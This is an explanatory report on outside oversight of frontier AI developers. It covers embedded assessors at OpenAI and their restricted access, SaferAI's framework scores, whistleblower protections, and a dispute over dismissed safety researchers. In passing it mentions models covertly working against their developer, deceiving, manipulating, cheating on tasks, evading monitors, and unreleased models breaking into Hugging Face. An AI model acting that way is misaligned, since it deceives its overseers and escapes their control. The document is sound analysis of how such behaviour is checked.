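Under the White House accord, outside assessors are the third layer of checks at frontier developers. Companies call several quite different checks "independent".

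| Check | What outsiders examine | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certification, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | How often a particular AI system fails |
| Evaluation of one model | What a model can do and how it behaves in tests | Accidents during training, and risky use inside the company |
| Audit of controls | Whether the company follows its own rules | Whether the rules are strict enough |
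| Embedded assessors | Internal records, unreleased models and staff | Anything the company keeps from them |

Evaluations of individual models are the best-established kind of assessment at frontier developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests in areas including deception, cyberattacks and the model's ability to plan laboratory work. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the breach supports it.

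AI developers still choose their own outside assessors, so those assessors may not be independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, auditors were instead assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

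### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Later that month OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments, which include time to fix problems before the assessors make them public (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

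| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own monitors may have missed |
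| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

The projects are small. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's project lasts six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for an outside assessment. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce wrote that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

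Assessors have even less access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, so an employee with a serious complaint is unlikely to raise it with them.

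If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee includes the only two directors of the nonprofit who do not also sit on the company's board, so an appeal can reach some people who are somewhat removed from the company, but nobody outside OpenAI's structure.

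OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and desks, but pays it no fee. OpenAI must approve each team member and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. The programme's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are useful because people in the field often move between developers and assessors. Goodfire is the least independent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. Such work could make models safer, but it is weak evidence for anyone outside the company.

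The assessors write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to do this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Both assessors may tell readers when these limits affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access requests OpenAI refused. These disclosures let readers judge how much of the company the assessors saw.

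The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which gets the full report, but it couldn't tell the public. Its published terms also don't let it delay a training run or a release.

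OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but writes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, as the assessors themselves describe their access as less than an employee's.

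### How developers' safety frameworks scored

Before 2026, several developers had committed in writing to very little checking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based 65 criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and calculated weighted averages.

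Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. The table shows eight of the companies' scores for three kinds of oversight.

| Company | Overall | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
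| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Even the companies with better scores made only limited promises. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. On a separate criterion, no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

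The scores measure written promises, so a company with good auditors but a short framework would score badly. The Google group may well have internal auditors who examine AI, even if Google DeepMind's framework does not mention them. The scoring also involves judgement, and a one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means nothing. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came third, but SaferAI helped it write its framework, which is a reason for some caution. The researchers published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check it.

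Several of these documents are now out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the study scored and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. In May, OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and EU rules. The accord then committed five developers to internal checks, outside assessment and a board committee. Two of the five, OpenAI and Meta, had scored zero for internal audit. Those promises would count in a new scoring only once the companies wrote them into their frameworks.

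### Protecting staff who report concerns

Employees often notice problems before auditors do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 review of 1,921 cases of fraud at work found that tips had uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audit 14% and external audit 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. With AI faults, unlike fraud, usually nobody is hiding the problem, but an employee may be the only person who knows that the team has started ignoring an alarm.

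Suppose a call-centre employee at the retailer sees that her manager records serious refund errors as minor ones to protect his bonus. She needs a way to report this without going through him. She could tell a risk specialist or the head of internal audit, or use an anonymous line run by an outside firm. A complaint about the chief executive should go directly to the chair of the board's audit committee. Someone from outside her department should investigate and tell her the result. In the EU, companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and normally respond within three months.

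An employee who reports a concern also has reason to fear for her job. In a 2010 study of large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that in 82% of fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, pushed out or given substantially different duties. Anonymity offers limited protection in a small AI team, where perhaps three people know about a failed test. A company can add protection by having internal audit review any dismissal, demotion or poor appraisal of someone who reported a concern in the past two years. California's SB 53 also protects some safety staff at frontier developers from retaliation.

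Developers' written promises to staff who raise concerns vary widely too. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% for encouraging staff to speak up. In its policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation, and a route to the directors for complaints about the officer in charge of the policy. OpenAI scored 25%, but in January 2026 it expanded its rules for raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the expanded rules the most comprehensive among frontier companies. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, had advised OpenAI on the earlier version.

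A good policy still depends on executives acting on the reports, which OpenAI's reportedly failed to do before the Hugging Face breach.

### OpenAI's reorganised safety teams

Safety staff can raise problems more freely if their own boss does not run the work they are criticising. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August OpenAI was reported to have disbanded its Preparedness team as part of a restructuring (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*), but the company said the team remained.

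Putting safety staff inside research can make sense because they learn about a new model early and can change how researchers train it, while a separate team may see it only when the launch is near. But the person who sets the safety staff's priorities and pay may also be responsible for finishing the model. Under the three lines model, safety researchers could work in the research department as long as someone outside it also checks the AI model.

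Outsiders can't tell whether the team still exists in any useful sense, because that depends on who does its work now. Internal auditors could find out fairly quickly by listing the assessments the team made before July, checking who has made each one since, and comparing the time and staff available then and now.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. A week later they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answers several accusations that were circulating.

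One was that they had leaked details of new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They denied it and said the resulting article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Others concerned their contacts outside the company. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and wrote that he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had understood that senior colleagues supported the work.

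Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she could read because of her work on recruitment. By her account, she had asked for her access to be removed, but the IT department had failed to do it. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI's position also deserves weight, because a frontier developer has to protect its model designs and the details of a security investigation, and it can't let each employee decide what to tell outsiders. If the three researchers broke clear rules, their work on safety would not excuse it. Employers also usually avoid publishing evidence about people they have dismissed, so the public gets a fuller account from the researchers, who have an obvious interest in how their conduct looks.

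The researchers argued that conduct OpenAI had considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, so the remaining staff could not tell what was allowed. They could be right about this even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say less to outside assessors. OpenAI could reassure them by publishing clear rules for talking to assessors. An investigator who reported to the Safety and Security Committee rather than to the executives involved could find out whether OpenAI had applied its old rules fairly.

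The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded assessors, avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and let staff speak openly with outside safety researchers. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. The worse fear did not come true, since OpenAI included METR in its programme in November, but the narrow access suggests that the other was at least partly justified.

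### Whether companies can police themselves

Some critics think that no internal arrangement can make a frontier developer safe. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

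In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that careful employees lend a company credibility and skill but cannot change its course. If competition determines how fast companies move, directors have a reason to carry on even after an honest auditor reports that a control has failed.

The companies reply that they hold back when it matters. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called its culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this. Anthropic's main defence, which Jared Kaplan gave in February, is that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it would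 delay its next model, which weakens the charge that it only races. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when it has done enough.

People who stay at AI companies or join them don't necessarily think the companies are safe. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit despite his warnings about the industry. The three dismissed researchers urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, and described researchers inside the company as a "frontline defense". If those researchers all left, the remaining staff might be less likely to notice a danger or report it.

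Although the two camps advise employees differently, many people inside the companies share Bengio's wish for limits that their employers can't set alone. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July appeal to the US government. The camps disagree mainly about whether insiders can do enough good before such limits exist. Safety staff have delayed or stopped some releases, but executives have also reportedly ignored their warnings, so the evidence is inconclusive.

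The largest American banks face stronger outside checks. Government examiners work inside them full-time, and the banks can't choose the examiners or withhold records from them. But after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found some of the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix them. Government examiners at a frontier AI developer would likewise need the power to stop a training run and the willingness to use it.
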